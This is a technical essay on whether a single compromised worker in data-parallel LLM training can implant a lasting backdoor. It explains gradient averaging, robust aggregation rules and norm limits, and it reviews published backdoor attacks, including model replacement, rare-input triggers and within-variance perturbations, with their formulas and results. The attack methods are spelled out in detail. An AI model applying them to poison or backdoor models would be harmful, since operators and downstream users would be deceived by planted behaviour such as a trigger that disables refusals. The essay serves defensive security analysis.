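# Whether one data-parallel worker among thousands can implant a lasting backdoor

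## How data-parallel training combines the workers' gradients

Data-parallel training is the usual way to train a large neural network on many processors at once. Each processor, or group of processors, reads a different slice of the training data and calculates how the network should change to fit that slice better. The system then averages these changes and applies the average to every copy of the network. Training large language models depends on this method because no single GPU (the chip that does most of the arithmetic) could process trillions of words in a useful time.

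If an attacker takes over one worker among thousands and makes it send false results, how much will those results affect the finished model? Could they plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, and would it last through the rest of training? To answer these questions, we first have to calculate how much one worker can change the average.

### One training step

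A language model is a very long list of numbers, its weights. During pretraining the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in existing text, and a formula called the loss scores how wrong the predictions are. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, giving how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Moving every weight a short way against its slope lowers the loss. The learning rate, ε, sets how far the weights move. With θ for the weights and G for the gradient:

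θ(new) = θ(old) − ε · G

In each training step, the system computes the gradient on one batch of text, which for a large model means millions of tokens, and then updates the weights. It does not compute G over all the training text. Most large runs also pass the averaged gradient through an optimizer such as AdamW or Muon, which transforms it before the weights are updated. The arithmetic below is therefore exact for the averaged gradient but only approximate for the weights.

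Data parallelism divides the batch among N workers. Each computes a gradient G_i on its own slice, and the system combines them, in the notation of Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGNS*, as:

G = (1/N) · (G_1 + G_2 + … + G_N)

A network operation called all-reduce adds up the workers' gradients and returns the total to each worker. Every copy of the model then makes the same update, so the copies stay identical. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes ordinary datacentre training as a sequence of barriers, in which no copy moves on until all of them have exchanged gradients. The exchange usually happens once per step, as in the Allen Institute for AI's training software, described in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026).

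### Signal, noise and dilution

Two honest workers with different text get different gradients. The standard model splits each honest gradient into two parts:

g_i = s + ξ_i

Here s is the signal, the gradient a worker would get from unlimited text, and ξ_i is noise that depends on which text worker i happened to get. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) assumes that the noises are independent, average to zero and have variance of at most σ², so σ is roughly the length of a typical noise vector.

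Independent noises point in unrelated directions, so they partly cancel when added. Their variances add, so the sum of N of them has variance Nσ² and a typical length of σ√N. Dividing by N reduces the typical length to σ/√N. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) states equivalently that the variance of a batch's gradient is inversely proportional to the batch size.

Suppose one worker adds a deviation d to the gradient it would honestly have sent. The average is then the signal, plus the averaged noise, plus d/N. This dilution shrinks the lone deviation by a factor of N, but the noise by only √N. With N = 10,000 and a deviation as long as one worker's ordinary noise, σ, the averaged noise has length σ/100 and the deviation σ/10,000, so the deviation is a hundredth of the noise in that step. In general, a deviation of length σ is 1/√N of the averaged noise.

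This argument that one worker hardly matters has an obvious flaw, because dilution divides whatever the worker sends but does not limit its size.

### What counts as one worker

The number of data-parallel workers, N, is often far smaller than the number of GPUs. A large model does not fit on one GPU, so engineers split each copy across a group of GPUs, called a replica, which acts as a single data-parallel worker.

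*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes the extreme case, a Meta run on about 98,000 GPUs, split into 12 replicas of 8,192 each and spread over four datacentre buildings. Meta settled on 10 to 20 replicas as a compromise. With more, smaller replicas, a breakdown takes out less of the cluster, but each replica has less memory to hold the whole training state. GPUs in the same position in different replicas add their gradients together, and each replica also uses data parallelism internally.

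Other runs fall in between. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's 405-billion-parameter model had a data-parallel degree of 64 on 8,192 GPUs and 128 on 16,384, but only 8 in the later stage that trained it on long documents. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a run that grew from 1,024 to 1,536 GPUs. The model's layers were split into 16 stages, which makes 64 and then 96 parallel groups. A smaller production cluster in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) had 6 replicas of ten servers each. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues at Nvidia, 2026) reports training speed for a two-trillion-parameter model on 12,288 GPUs, with most layers' weights divided among groups of 64.

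| Run | GPUs | GPUs per group | Groups (N) | Share of one group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From Detection to Recovery* | 480 | 80 | 6 | 17% |
| Salpekar and colleagues | 98,304 | 8,192 | 12 | 8.3% |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, long documents | 16,384 | 2,048 | 8 | 12.5% |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, main stage at full size | 16,384 | 128 | 128 | 0.8% |
| *A.X K1 Technical Report*, after expansion | 1,536 | 16 | 96 | 1.0% |
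| Fan and colleagues | 12,288 | 64 | 192 | 0.5% |

An attacker who controlled one of Meta's replicas would control a twelfth of every update, but would need to control 8,192 GPUs to do so. "One worker" more naturally means a single GPU or server, in which case the number of workers depends on how the run divides its work.

In the main stage of Llama 3's training, each replica of the model is split across 128 GPUs. The layers are divided into 16 successive stages, and each layer's matrices are divided among 8 GPUs. One GPU therefore computes the gradient for about 1/128 of the weights, and it is one of 128 contributors to the gradient for those weights. A server of eight GPUs computes the gradient for about a sixteenth of the layers, also as one of 128 contributors. In Nvidia's arrangement, the GPUs in a group divide the storage among themselves, but each GPU fetches a layer's full weights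 when it needs them and processes its own text sequence, so a single GPU is one of 12,288 contributors.

Even that holds only for the weights that every token passes through. Both the Nvidia model and A.X K1 are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Each expert sits on only some of the GPUs. Nvidia spread its experts over 64 GPUs, so 192 of the 12,288 GPUs compute the gradient for a given expert. A.X K1 spread its experts over 8 GPUs, and only 12 of its 1,536 GPUs compute the gradient for a given expert. One compromised GPU there could therefore supply about a twelfth of the gradient for the experts it hosts. A worker's share of the cluster can be much smaller than its share of the gradient for particular weights.

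The size of each worker's slice also matters, because it sets σ. The gradient noise scale is the number of tokens at which noise and signal have equal length. Aach and colleagues measured it on language models of up to one billion parameters and found values between 500,000 and one million tokens towards the end of well-tuned runs. In the full-size main stage, a Llama 3 replica processed about 131,000 tokens per step. If the same noise scale applied, its noise would be two to three times as long as the signal. A single GPU processed 8,192 tokens, which would make the noise eight to eleven times as long. Over Llama 3's whole batch of 16 million tokens, the noise would shrink to about a fifth of the signal. These figures are rough, because the noise scale may well be different for models hundreds of times larger, but it is clear enough that an honest worker sends mostly noise and that normal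 gradients vary widely.

If the total batch size stays fixed as the number of workers N grows, each worker's slice shrinks and the noise in its gradient, σ, grows as √N. After averaging, a deviation of length σ is therefore proportional to 1/√N rather than 1/N. An attacker who stays within the normal noise loses less influence in a bigger cluster than dividing by N suggests.

### Robust aggregation rules, and whether anyone uses them

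Computer scientists call a worker Byzantine if it may send anything at all, through malice or malfunction. Against such a worker the plain average has no defence: "even one worker can arbitrarily distort the average", as *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) puts it, and *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) makes the same point. Researchers have therefore proposed robust aggregation rules to replace it. Three recur in the experiments:

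- The coordinate-wise median takes, for each weight separately, the middle one of the N values that the workers sent.
- The trimmed mean discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest values for each weight and averages the rest. (Some versions keep the values nearest the median instead.)
- Krum selects one worker's entire gradient, the one closest to most of the others, and throws the rest away.

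If five workers send gradients of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1,000 for one weight, the average is 200.8. The median is 1.0, and a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values is about 1.03. According to *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019), the trimmed mean and Krum were designed to withstand corruption of fewer than half the workers.

The large training runs with published details simply add the workers' gradients together. Llama 3 summed gradients across data-parallel workers at 32-bit precision. Fan and colleagues describe network switches that can do part of the adding while the data is in transit. In Meta's 98,000-GPU design, a replica that has just recovered from a breakdown sends a gradient of all zeros for one step so that it can rejoin, which is harmless because zeros do not change the sum. A general handbook, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026),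 likewise presents averaging by all-reduce as the way data parallelism works.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a two-stage exchange for the gradients of the expert weights. Each worker first receives the others' separate gradients for its portion of the weights, and then adds them up. The worker could have taken a median instead with no extra network traffic. DeepSeek chose this exchange to limit rounding errors, and the report describes no filtering of outliers.

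There are decent reasons besides habit to average gradients instead of using a robust rule such as the median. Most all-reduce methods combine gradients as they pass between machines, so no machine holds the N separate gradients that a median needs. Robust rules can also damage training when nobody is attacking. In an example from Karimireddy and colleagues, an odd number of honest workers each send +1 or −1 with equal chance. The true mean is 0, but the median and Krum, another robust rule, always return +1 or −1, however many workers there are. In a skewed distribution they analyse, the mean is 1.5 and the median stays near 1.26. On a set of handwritten digits in which some digits were much rarer than others, the median and Krum learned the two most common digits and ignored the other eight. They warn specifically about language data, where rare but large gradients are common and a rule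 that favours central values treats them as outliers.

Ownership is probably the bigger reason. Avraham and colleagues, who trained a model on volunteers' machines, list a stable pool of hardware owned by the operator among the assumptions of ordinary training. A company that owns all its machines expects some of them to fail, but doesn't expect anyone to use them to send falsified gradients.

### The attack in question

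A backdoor is a behaviour planted during training that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In an image classifier, the trigger might be a small square in one corner that makes the model label any picture as a "4". In a language model, it might be a rare phrase that stops the model from refusing requests. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour. A good backdoor also leaves behaviour on ordinary inputs unchanged. This appeals to attackers because, as Baruch and colleagues point out, merely ruining the training gains them little and alerts the operator, who can start excluding groups of workers to find the one responsible.

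The attacker here controls only what one worker sends at each step. Honest parties control the training code, the other workers' data, the saved copies of the model and any later training. The attacker need not own the worker's machine, because intercepting its messages on the network would be enough, as Baruch and colleagues note. Theoretical work often assumes a stronger attacker. Karimireddy and colleagues, for example, let the Byzantine workers see everything that the honest ones compute. A defence that holds against that attacker also holds against a weaker one, but a single worker may not be able to carry out an attack that needs such knowledge.

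How much of a cluster its operator has to trust depends on whether one worker can plant a lasting backdoor. If averaging makes one worker harmless, the operator can tolerate a few compromised servers as long as most are secure. If not, the operator has to trust every server, its network connection and everyone with access to it. The set of servers also changes during training. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, so a run of several months would keep bringing in replaced and repaired machines.

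## One worker with no limit on what it sends

A worker that multiplies its contribution by N cancels the dilution. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), which introduced Krum, proves more generally that a single Byzantine worker can make the average equal any chosen vector, and that no other fixed weighting of the workers prevents this.

### The lemma

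Suppose the system combines the gradients V_1 to V_N using fixed multipliers λ_1 to λ_N, none of them zero:

F = λ_1·V_1 + λ_2·V_2 + … + λ_N·V_N

The plain average is the case where every multiplier is 1/N. Let U be the result the attacker wants and let worker N be the attacker. It sends

V_N = (1/λ_N) · (U − λ_1·V_1 − … − λ_(N−1)·V_(N−1))

If we multiply this by λ_N and add the honest workers' terms, those terms cancel and leave F = U, which completes the proof. For the plain average, the attacker sends N·U minus the sum of the honest gradients.

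Suppose five workers each send a gradient for a single weight. Four are honest and send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, which add up to 4.0. The fifth is an attacker that wants the average to be −2, so it sends 5 × (−2) − 4.0 = −14, which makes the average (4.0 − 14)/5 = −2. With 1,000 workers, if the 999 honest gradients averaged 1.0, the attacker would have to send 1,000 × (−2) − 999 = −2,999. The required value grows with the number of workers, but a 32-bit floating-point number can hold values up to about 10^38, far larger than the attacker needs.

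Setting the attacker's multiplier to zero would stop the attack, but as Blanchard and colleagues point out, the operator would first have to know which worker was the attacker. They proposed Krum, which compares every pair of gradients. For 1,000 workers, that is 499,500 comparisons between vectors with one entry per model parameter.

The proof assumes that the attacker sees what the honest workers send before it responds, which a lone worker in a cluster normally can't do. Without that information, the worker can't set the average to a value it chooses, but it can still shift the average by any vector d. If there are N workers, it does this by sending its honest gradient plus N·d, which shifts the average by exactly d whatever the others send.

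So an unlimited worker can push the weights in any direction. To plant a backdoor, it also needs to know which direction does that.

### Model replacement

Most experiments on this come from federated learning, a way to train one model on many people's devices without collecting their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to some participants. Each trains it for several steps on their own data and returns the total change in the weights, called a pseudo-gradient. The server averages these changes and applies the result.

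Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, used this update rule, where n is the total number of participants, m the number in the round, L_i the model that participant i ends up with and η a learning rate that the server sets:

θ(new) = θ + (η/n) · [(L_1 − θ) + … + (L_m − θ)]

The server multiplies every participant's change by η/n, which was 1/100 in both of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' main experiments. The attacker trains a model X that does the ordinary task well and also contains the backdoor, then submits 100·(X − θ) instead of X − θ. The server's multiplication turns this back into X − θ, so the new model is X plus a hundredth of the honest participants' changes. Late in training those changes mostly cancel out, so the new model is close to X, which is why they called the method model replacement. The method uses the lemma but treats the honest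 terms as roughly zero, so the attacker doesn't need to see them.

They tried it on two tasks:

- **Image classification.** There were 100 participants, with 10 in each round, training a network of 2.7 million weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The backdoor made the model label certain cars as birds: green cars, cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of a striped wall. Only the attacker had training pictures of these.
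- **Word prediction.** There were 83,293 participants, each one a Reddit user with their own posts, and 100 took part in each round. The network had 10 million weights. The backdoor made it complete a chosen phrase with a chosen word, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is".

One attacker taking part in one round immediately raised the attack success rate to almost 100%, without reducing accuracy on the ordinary task. The success rate then declined over later rounds, at a speed that depended on the backdoor. An attacker who trained on the same poisoned data but didn't scale up the result failed to plant the backdoor in a single round, so the single-round attack depended on scaling.

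Attackers who controlled more participants could also keep renewing the backdoor. In the word-prediction task, controlling 8 of about 80,000 participants (0.01%) gave an average success rate of 50% over 100 rounds. To get a similar effect from poisoned data alone, the attacker needed 400 participants according to the paper's introduction, but about 2,000 (2.5%) according to its results section. In the image task, controlling 1% of participants and scaling their updates worked as well as controlling 20% without scaling.

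Multiplying by less than the full 100 still gave high success rates, so the attacker could succeed with only a rough idea of the server's settings. Scaling also put ten backdoors into the word model at once. Each had a success rate of at least 90%, and the model lost less than 1% of its ordinary accuracy.

### The dispute over norm limits

Model replacement depends on sending an update about a hundred times longer than normal. The natural defense is a per-worker norm limit M, where the server shrinks any longer update to length M before averaging. One worker out of N can then move the average by at most M/N, so averaging again dilutes its influence.

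Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested such a limit themselves, together with random noise added to the average, in rounds of 1,000 participants. The attack still worked when the attacker controlled at least 50 of them (5%). Limits tight enough and noise strong enough to stop it also made the model much worse at ordinary prediction. They presented this as a weakness of the defence, since anyone running federated learning has to expect some malicious phones. But for an operator worried about one bad server, raising the number of attackers needed from 1 to 50 is a large improvement.

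Sun, Kairouz and colleagues were more optimistic about norm limits in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019). They used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 people in each round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain writers' sevens as ones. Honest participants could hold correctly labelled examples of those sevens, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues had ruled out. Sun and colleagues made either 3.3% of participants malicious, which put one attacker in every round, or 0.33%, which put one in every tenth round. Even without a defence, the attack got weaker once fewer than 1% of participants were malicious.

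They then tried limits of 3, 5 and 10 on the length of each update, against an attacker who took part in every round, knew the limit and sent updates as long as it allowed. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2, so even a limit of 3 hardly affected honest participants. That limit stopped the attack with hardly any loss of accuracy on the ordinary task. This is unsurprising, because an update of length 3, averaged over 30 participants, moves the model by only 0.1. A limit of 5 was not enough alone, but adding a little random noise to the weights weakened the attack further, with a small loss of accuracy.

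The next paper answered the question in Sun's title. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails: Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning*, chose triggers that hardly ever occur in honest participants' data. If nobody else trains on an input, nobody's updates correct what the attacker teaches the model about it. They tested five tasks:

| Task | Participants | Per round | Rare input | Planted output |
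|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 200 | 10 | Southwest Airlines planes | "truck" |
| Handwritten digits | 3,383 | 30 | Sevens from old Swedish church records | "1" |
| Large photographs (ImageNet) | 1,000 | 10 | People in traditional Cretan costume | An unrelated label |
| Sentiment of tweets | 1,948 | 10 | Praise for the director Yorgos Lanthimos | "negative" |
| Next word on Reddit | 80,000 | 100 | Sentences about Athens | A word that makes the sentence negative |

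Wang and colleagues report that the backdoors took hold when 0.5% to 1% of the participants were malicious. To keep its update under a norm limit, the attacker kept its model close to the current shared model throughout its own training. In the tests of defences, each round had ten participants and one attacker took part in every tenth round, so 1% of all updates were malicious. An attacker that could send any update got past all five defences tried on the small photographs and the tweets: a norm limit, Krum, a variant of Krum that averages several gradients, a form of median, and weak noise. Stronger noise helped but reduced accuracy on the ordinary task. An attacker that could only change its training data still got past the norm limit and the median, but both forms of Krum blocked it on the photographs.

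The attack weakened when honest participants also held the rare inputs with correct labels, but it was still fairly strong when they held half of them. Wider networks learned the backdoor more easily than narrower ones. Even the widest networks tested were tiny compared with language models, so if that trend continues at larger sizes, it favours the attacker.

Sun and Wang got seemingly contradictory results because they measured different things, as *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) showed. The paper tested backdoors on common inputs, such as ordinary sevens, and on rare inputs in the same set-up, with one attacker among 30 participants per round for digits and 40 for photographs. On common inputs, a norm limit stopped every one-round attack tested. Without a limit, an attacker who took part in every round kept its success rate above 95% for digits and 80% for photographs,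 but a suitable limit stopped this attacker too. Limits helped much less against backdoors on rare inputs. Lycklama and colleagues attribute the difference to memorisation, because a model has to memorise unusual examples to do well on them and can memorise an attacker's examples in the same way.

An attacker who can choose the trigger will choose a rare one, so Wang's results are more relevant to a secret phrase in a language model. But they leave open whether one worker in thousands could implant a backdoor, because Wang's attacker was one of at most 100 participants, and often one of ten, in the rounds it joined. Under the same norm limit, one worker in 1,000 can have only a hundredth of the influence that one in ten can.

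### Realistic numbers of attackers

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, objected that most of this research assumed far too many attackers. For example, an attacker who controlled a quarter of the users of Google's phone keyboard would control about 250 million phones. They argued that an attacker might realistically poison the data of 0.1% of participants, or take full control of 0.01%. They simulated between 1,000 and 34,000 participants, with 25 to 50 in each round.

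With a norm limit, every attack the researchers tried lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, even when 1% of participants were malicious. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of participants malicious, the accuracy loss stayed below five points. They concluded that the norm limit, which needs little computation, was enough and that elaborate robust aggregation rules were mostly unnecessary.

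This is reassuring for phone keyboards but provides little evidence about backdoors, because Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only attacks meant to make the model worse at everything. They say in an appendix that simple mislabelling can plant a backdoor despite the best defences of the time.

They also found that plain averaging with no limit did better than its reputation suggests, because attackers were rarely selected. Their handwriting task had 34,000 participants, with 50 in each round. If 0.01% of participants are malicious, an attacker is selected about once in 200 rounds, or two or three times in the 500-round run. A selected attacker can stop the model from learning anything further. But they scored each run by the best accuracy it reached in any round, so a run that an attacker wrecked late would still score well. The size of the loss is also unclear, since for this task they report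 a fall of ten points in the introduction and about two in the results section. In a training cluster, every worker contributes to every step, so plain averaging loses the protection that random selection gave it on phones.

Shejwalkar and colleagues discuss an arrangement closer to a cluster, in which up to 100 organisations such as banks or hospitals all take part in every round. They did not test false updates there. They dismissed the possibility because an attacker would have to break into a professionally run system and stay in it. This argument is about how hard it is to take over a worker and doesn't cover what the worker could do afterwards.

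### Why global gradient clipping is a different defence

Large language-model runs usually do have a limit on length, but it applies after the averaging. Global gradient clipping shrinks the averaged gradient whenever it is longer than a cap c:

G(clipped) = G · min(1, c/‖G‖)

Here ‖G‖ is the length of G. Engineers use clipping to keep an unusual batch from changing the weights too much. It multiplies G by a single number, which shortens the step without changing its direction.

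Suppose there are 1,000 workers and the cap is 1. The honest signal has length 0.5 and points north, and the attacker wants to move the weights east. If we ignore noise, the 999 honest workers contribute 999 × 0.5/1,000, or about 0.5, northward to the average. The attacker sends a vector of length 50,000 pointing east, which averaging reduces to 50. The combined gradient has length just over 50, so clipping divides both the northward and eastward parts by about 50.

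| Limit in force | Honest part (north) | Attacker's part (east) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 50 |
| Global gradient clipping at 1 | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| Per-worker norm limit of 5 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

With global clipping, the step has the permitted length and points almost exactly in the attacker's chosen direction. Clipping also makes the honest signal 50 times weaker, so the other 999 workers have almost no effect on that step. A per-worker norm limit of 5 would allow for an honest worker whose noise is ten times as long as the signal, and would limit the attacker's contribution to 5/1,000, a hundredth of the honest signal.

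The attacker doesn't need to be this crude. If it sends a vector of length 500, it contributes a length of 0.5 to the average, the same as the honest workers. The combined gradient is then about 0.71 long, so clipping is not triggered.

Global clipping does prevent model replacement in one step. Suppose the backdoored model X is a distance of 1 from the current weights and the learning rate is 0.0001. Under plain gradient descent, replacing the model in one step takes an averaged gradient of length 10,000. If clipping caps that length at 1, the attacker needs at least 10,000 steps. Optimizers such as AdamW change the number of steps, because they rescale each weight's gradient according to its recent size, but they also spread the change over many steps. The attacker would have to control its worker for longer, which would give the operator more chances to notice. An operator who records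 the gradient's length before clipping would see it jump from 0.5 to 50 in the first example, but could not tell from that total which worker was responsible.

### From phones to a training cluster

The lemma applies unchanged to a cluster, because all-reduce adds the gradients and the proof uses only addition. Applying the success rates from federated learning to a cluster requires more care.

A compromised server takes part in every training step, while a phone may be picked once or never. This helps the attacker, who gets hundreds of thousands of chances to push the model toward the backdoor over a long run. Wang and colleagues found that even attackers who took part infrequently planted their backdoor if training went on long enough.

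Other differences from federated learning also help the operator. A federated participant submits the result of several training steps, so it can submit a finished backdoored model in the same format. In a cluster, each worker sends one gradient per step, and the average goes through clipping and an optimizer, which makes it much harder to insert a finished model. Model replacement also works best when the honest updates are small and cancel out, but early in pretraining the honest workers' gradients share a strong common direction. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors planted early disappeared quickly.

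Honest workers in a cluster also send more similar updates than phones do. Phone users write about different things, so a server that rejects unusual updates also rejects some from honest users whose writing is unusual. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues replaced the average with a median, their word model's accuracy fell from 19.3% to 16.2% even without an attack. A cluster assigns text to workers more or less at random, so their gradients differ mainly by chance. An operator could therefore set a fairly tight per-worker norm limit without harming honest workers. An attacker can respond by staying within the normal variation, which *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) classes as statistics-based evasion.

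None of these experiments had one attacker among thousands of workers whose updates were all averaged together. The nearest is Bagdasaryan's test with 1,000 participants in a round, in which the attacker needed to control about 50 of them once a norm limit and noise were in place. That test measured success after a single round, so it doesn't rule out that a lone worker could succeed by sending malicious updates under the limit for months.

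A cluster would also need a way to enforce a per-worker norm limit. A malicious worker will not shorten its own gradient, so another machine has to check it, which is hard when all-reduce adds up the gradients on the way. Federated learning has the same difficulty when it uses secure aggregation, a form of encryption that lets the server read only the total. Lycklama and colleagues built RoFL to get around this by having each participant attach a cryptographic proof that its hidden update is within the limit. A cluster owned by one company does not need to hide gradients from its other machines, so a simpler check would do. For example, DeepSeek's two-stage exchange would let the receiving machines measure the separate expert gradients before adding them up.

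## Changes hidden within normal variance

A per-worker norm limit stops a worker from sending a gradient thousands of times too long, but it cannot exclude gradients that look normal. Honest gradients differ widely from one another, so an attacker can add a small change, called a within-variance perturbation, and still look like an honest worker. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch et al.) calculates how large this change can be and uses it to plant backdoors in small image classifiers. The attack beat every robust aggregation rule tested but was much less effective against plain averaging.

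### Estimating what honest workers send

The attacker controls m of the N workers and treats each weight in the model separately. For weight j, the honest workers' values have a mean μ_j and a standard deviation σ_j. Baruch and colleagues assume that these values follow a normal distribution, because all workers draw their data from the same pool. The corrupted workers first do their training honestly. Their own data is a random sample of the whole, so the mean and spread of their results are estimates of μ_j and σ_j for everyone. The attacker therefore doesn't need to see anything that the honest workers send, which makes this attack more realistic than those that assume an all-seeing attacker. (In these experiments the workers return updated weights instead of gradients, but the method is the same.)

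With 12 corrupted workers, the estimated mean is typically off by σ/√12, or about 0.29σ, and the estimated spread is off by about a fifth. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Baruch and colleagues asked how many workers count as a representative sample, and whether the corrupted workers in the experiments used only their own data.

The need to estimate the normal variance of gradients probably wouldn't stop a lone worker from hiding a change within it. The worker has only one honest gradient per step, which isn't enough to calculate a spread, but it could compare its gradients over several steps. It also receives the average of all workers' gradients from each earlier step through all-reduce.

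### How far a forged value can go

The trimmed mean that Baruch and colleagues analyse finds the median of the N values for a weight, keeps the N − 2m values nearest to it, and averages those. To steer the result, the attacker tries to make its own value the median. All m corrupted workers send the same value, z standard deviations above the mean. If enough honest workers happen to have values higher than that, the forged value ends up in the middle. The number of honest workers needed is

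s = ⌊N/2 + 1⌋ − m

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Let Φ(z) be the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations above its mean. The largest deviation the attacker can use is then

z-max = the largest z for which Φ(z) < (N − s)/N

In the paper's example, the attacker controls 24 of 50 workers and needs s = 2 honest workers with higher values to reach a majority of 26. That makes (N − s)/N equal to 48/50, or 0.96, and 96% of a normal distribution lies below μ + 1.75σ. The 24 workers therefore all send that value for every weight, and Baruch and colleagues expect at least two honest workers to send higher values.

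That expectation is a little optimistic. The formula is based on finding two high values among 50 workers, but only 26 are honest. A reviewer of the version Baruch and colleagues submitted wrote the fraction as (N − m − s)/(N − m), which counts only honest workers. This gives 24/26, or about 0.92, which lowers z-max to 1.43.

| Corrupted workers | Honest workers needed (s) | z-max, dividing by all workers | z-max, dividing by honest workers |
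|---|---|---|---|
| 24 of 50 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.43 |
| 12 of 51 | 14 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 1 of 1,001 | 500 | 0.001 | 0 |

Only the 1.75 comes from the paper. The other values are new calculations with the two versions of the formula.

The middle row matches the paper's experiments, which used 51 workers, usually with 12 corrupted. Some used a z of 1 or 1.5, above both values of z-max. Baruch and colleagues justified 1.5 with the 24-of-50 example. At that distance, 12 workers can still pull a trimmed mean towards them, but they can't count on becoming the median. The backdoor experiments mostly used z = 0.2, which is below both values. Later researchers have also departed from the formula. *FedSECA* (2024), a paper on a different aggregation rule, found the formula ineffective for small groups of organisations and set z by hand at slightly above 1.

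### One worker in 1,001

A majority of 1,001 workers is 501. A single attacker supplies one value, so the values of 500 of the 1,000 honest workers must lie above it. The paper's formula gives (1,001 − 500)/1,001, or 0.5005, which corresponds to a z-max of about 0.001. The stricter version gives exactly 0.5. Half of a normal distribution lies above its mean, so z-max is zero, and a lone worker can make its value the median only by sending what the median would have been anyway.

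Under a coordinate-wise median, a malicious worker gains almost nothing by sending a more extreme value. Near the centre, 1,000 honest values lie about 0.0025σ apart, so one extra value on the high side moves the median by half a gap, or about 0.00125σ. The shift is the same whether that value is 1.5 or a million standard deviations out.

A trimmed mean designed for one attacker discards the highest and lowest values and averages the other 999. It would usually keep a forged value at 1.5σ, since about 67 of the honest workers would be higher, and that value would raise the result by 1.5σ/999, or 0.0015σ. At around 3σ, the forged value becomes extreme enough that the rule starts to discard it, so the attacker can shift the result by at most about 0.003σ. The noise left after averaging 1,000 honest workers is about ten times larger, at 0.03σ.

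### Building a backdoor inside the permitted range

An attacker who only wants to ruin the model can push every weight by the maximum amount. A backdoor requires a particular combination of changes, and each of them has to stay inside the range. Baruch and colleagues find such a combination by training. The attacker starts from the estimated mean weights and trains on triggered inputs with the outputs it wants, using this loss:

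Loss = α · ℓ_backdoor + (1 − α) · ℓ_Δ

The first term, ℓ_backdoor, is the ordinary training loss on the triggered inputs, and it falls as the model learns the planted behaviour. The second term penalises changes to the weights:

ℓ_Δ = Σ_j [(new_j − old_j) / (z · σ_j)]²

It measures each change as a fraction of the distance allowed for that weight. A change of half the allowed distance adds 0.25 to the penalty, while a change of twice the distance adds 4. Weights on which honest workers disagree a lot can therefore move further than weights on which they agree. (A small minimum for z · σ_j prevents division by nearly zero.)

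The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two aims. If it is too high, the weights move so far that a robust rule discards them, so Baruch and colleagues advise the attacker to use the lowest α that still plants the backdoor. The penalty only discourages large changes, so after training the attacker also clips any weight still outside μ_j ± z·σ_j to that range. All the corrupted workers then send the same result, and the attacker repeats this in the next round.

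The loss resembles the one Bagdasaryan and colleagues used in federated learning, which also kept the attacker's model close to the shared model. Here the measured spread among workers sets the permitted distance. This suits a cluster, where honest workers' gradients vary less than phone users' updates do.

### Results with 12 of 51 workers

Baruch and colleagues trained two small networks, one with about 80,000 weights on MNIST (a set of handwritten digits) and one with about a million weights on CIFAR-10. They compared the plain average, a trimmed mean, Krum, and Bulyan, which applies Krum repeatedly to choose a set of workers and then takes a trimmed mean of their values.

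In the main backdoor experiment, the trigger was a bright 5×5-pixel square in the top left corner, and the planted output was class 0. In every round the attacker trained on 1,000 random images with the square added. Twelve of the 51 workers (24%) were corrupted, and z was 0.2. The table gives the attack success rate on images with the square that the attacker had not trained on, followed by the accuracy on ordinary images.

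| Aggregation rule | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary accuracy, MNIST | Ordinary accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | – | 96.1% | 59.6% |
| Plain average | 36.9% | 7.3% | 96.0% | 59.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 100% | 80.7% | 95.3% | 55.6% |
| Krum | 100% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 52.5% |
| Bulyan | 99.9% | 84.3% | 95.3% | 51.9% |

The CIFAR-10 backdoor failed completely under plain averaging, since its success rate was 7.3% and random guessing among ten classes would produce class 0 about 10% of the time. It mostly worked under the robust rules, but ordinary accuracy was four to eight points lower. Baruch and colleagues argue that operators training for a new task wouldn't notice this loss, because they wouldn't know what accuracy to expect. The robust rules may have caused part of the loss. The table has no figures for them without an attack, and Karimireddy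 and colleagues found that such rules can damage training even when every worker is honest.

The other backdoor was a single image. The attacker picked one of the first three training images and taught the model to give it the next label, for example calling a 5 a 6. Baruch and colleagues report that the model gave the planted label more than 95% of the time in the experiment as a whole, including the runs with the plain average. Ordinary accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 59.6% to 58.4% with the plain average, 57.9% with the trimmed mean and about 54% with Krum and Bulyan.

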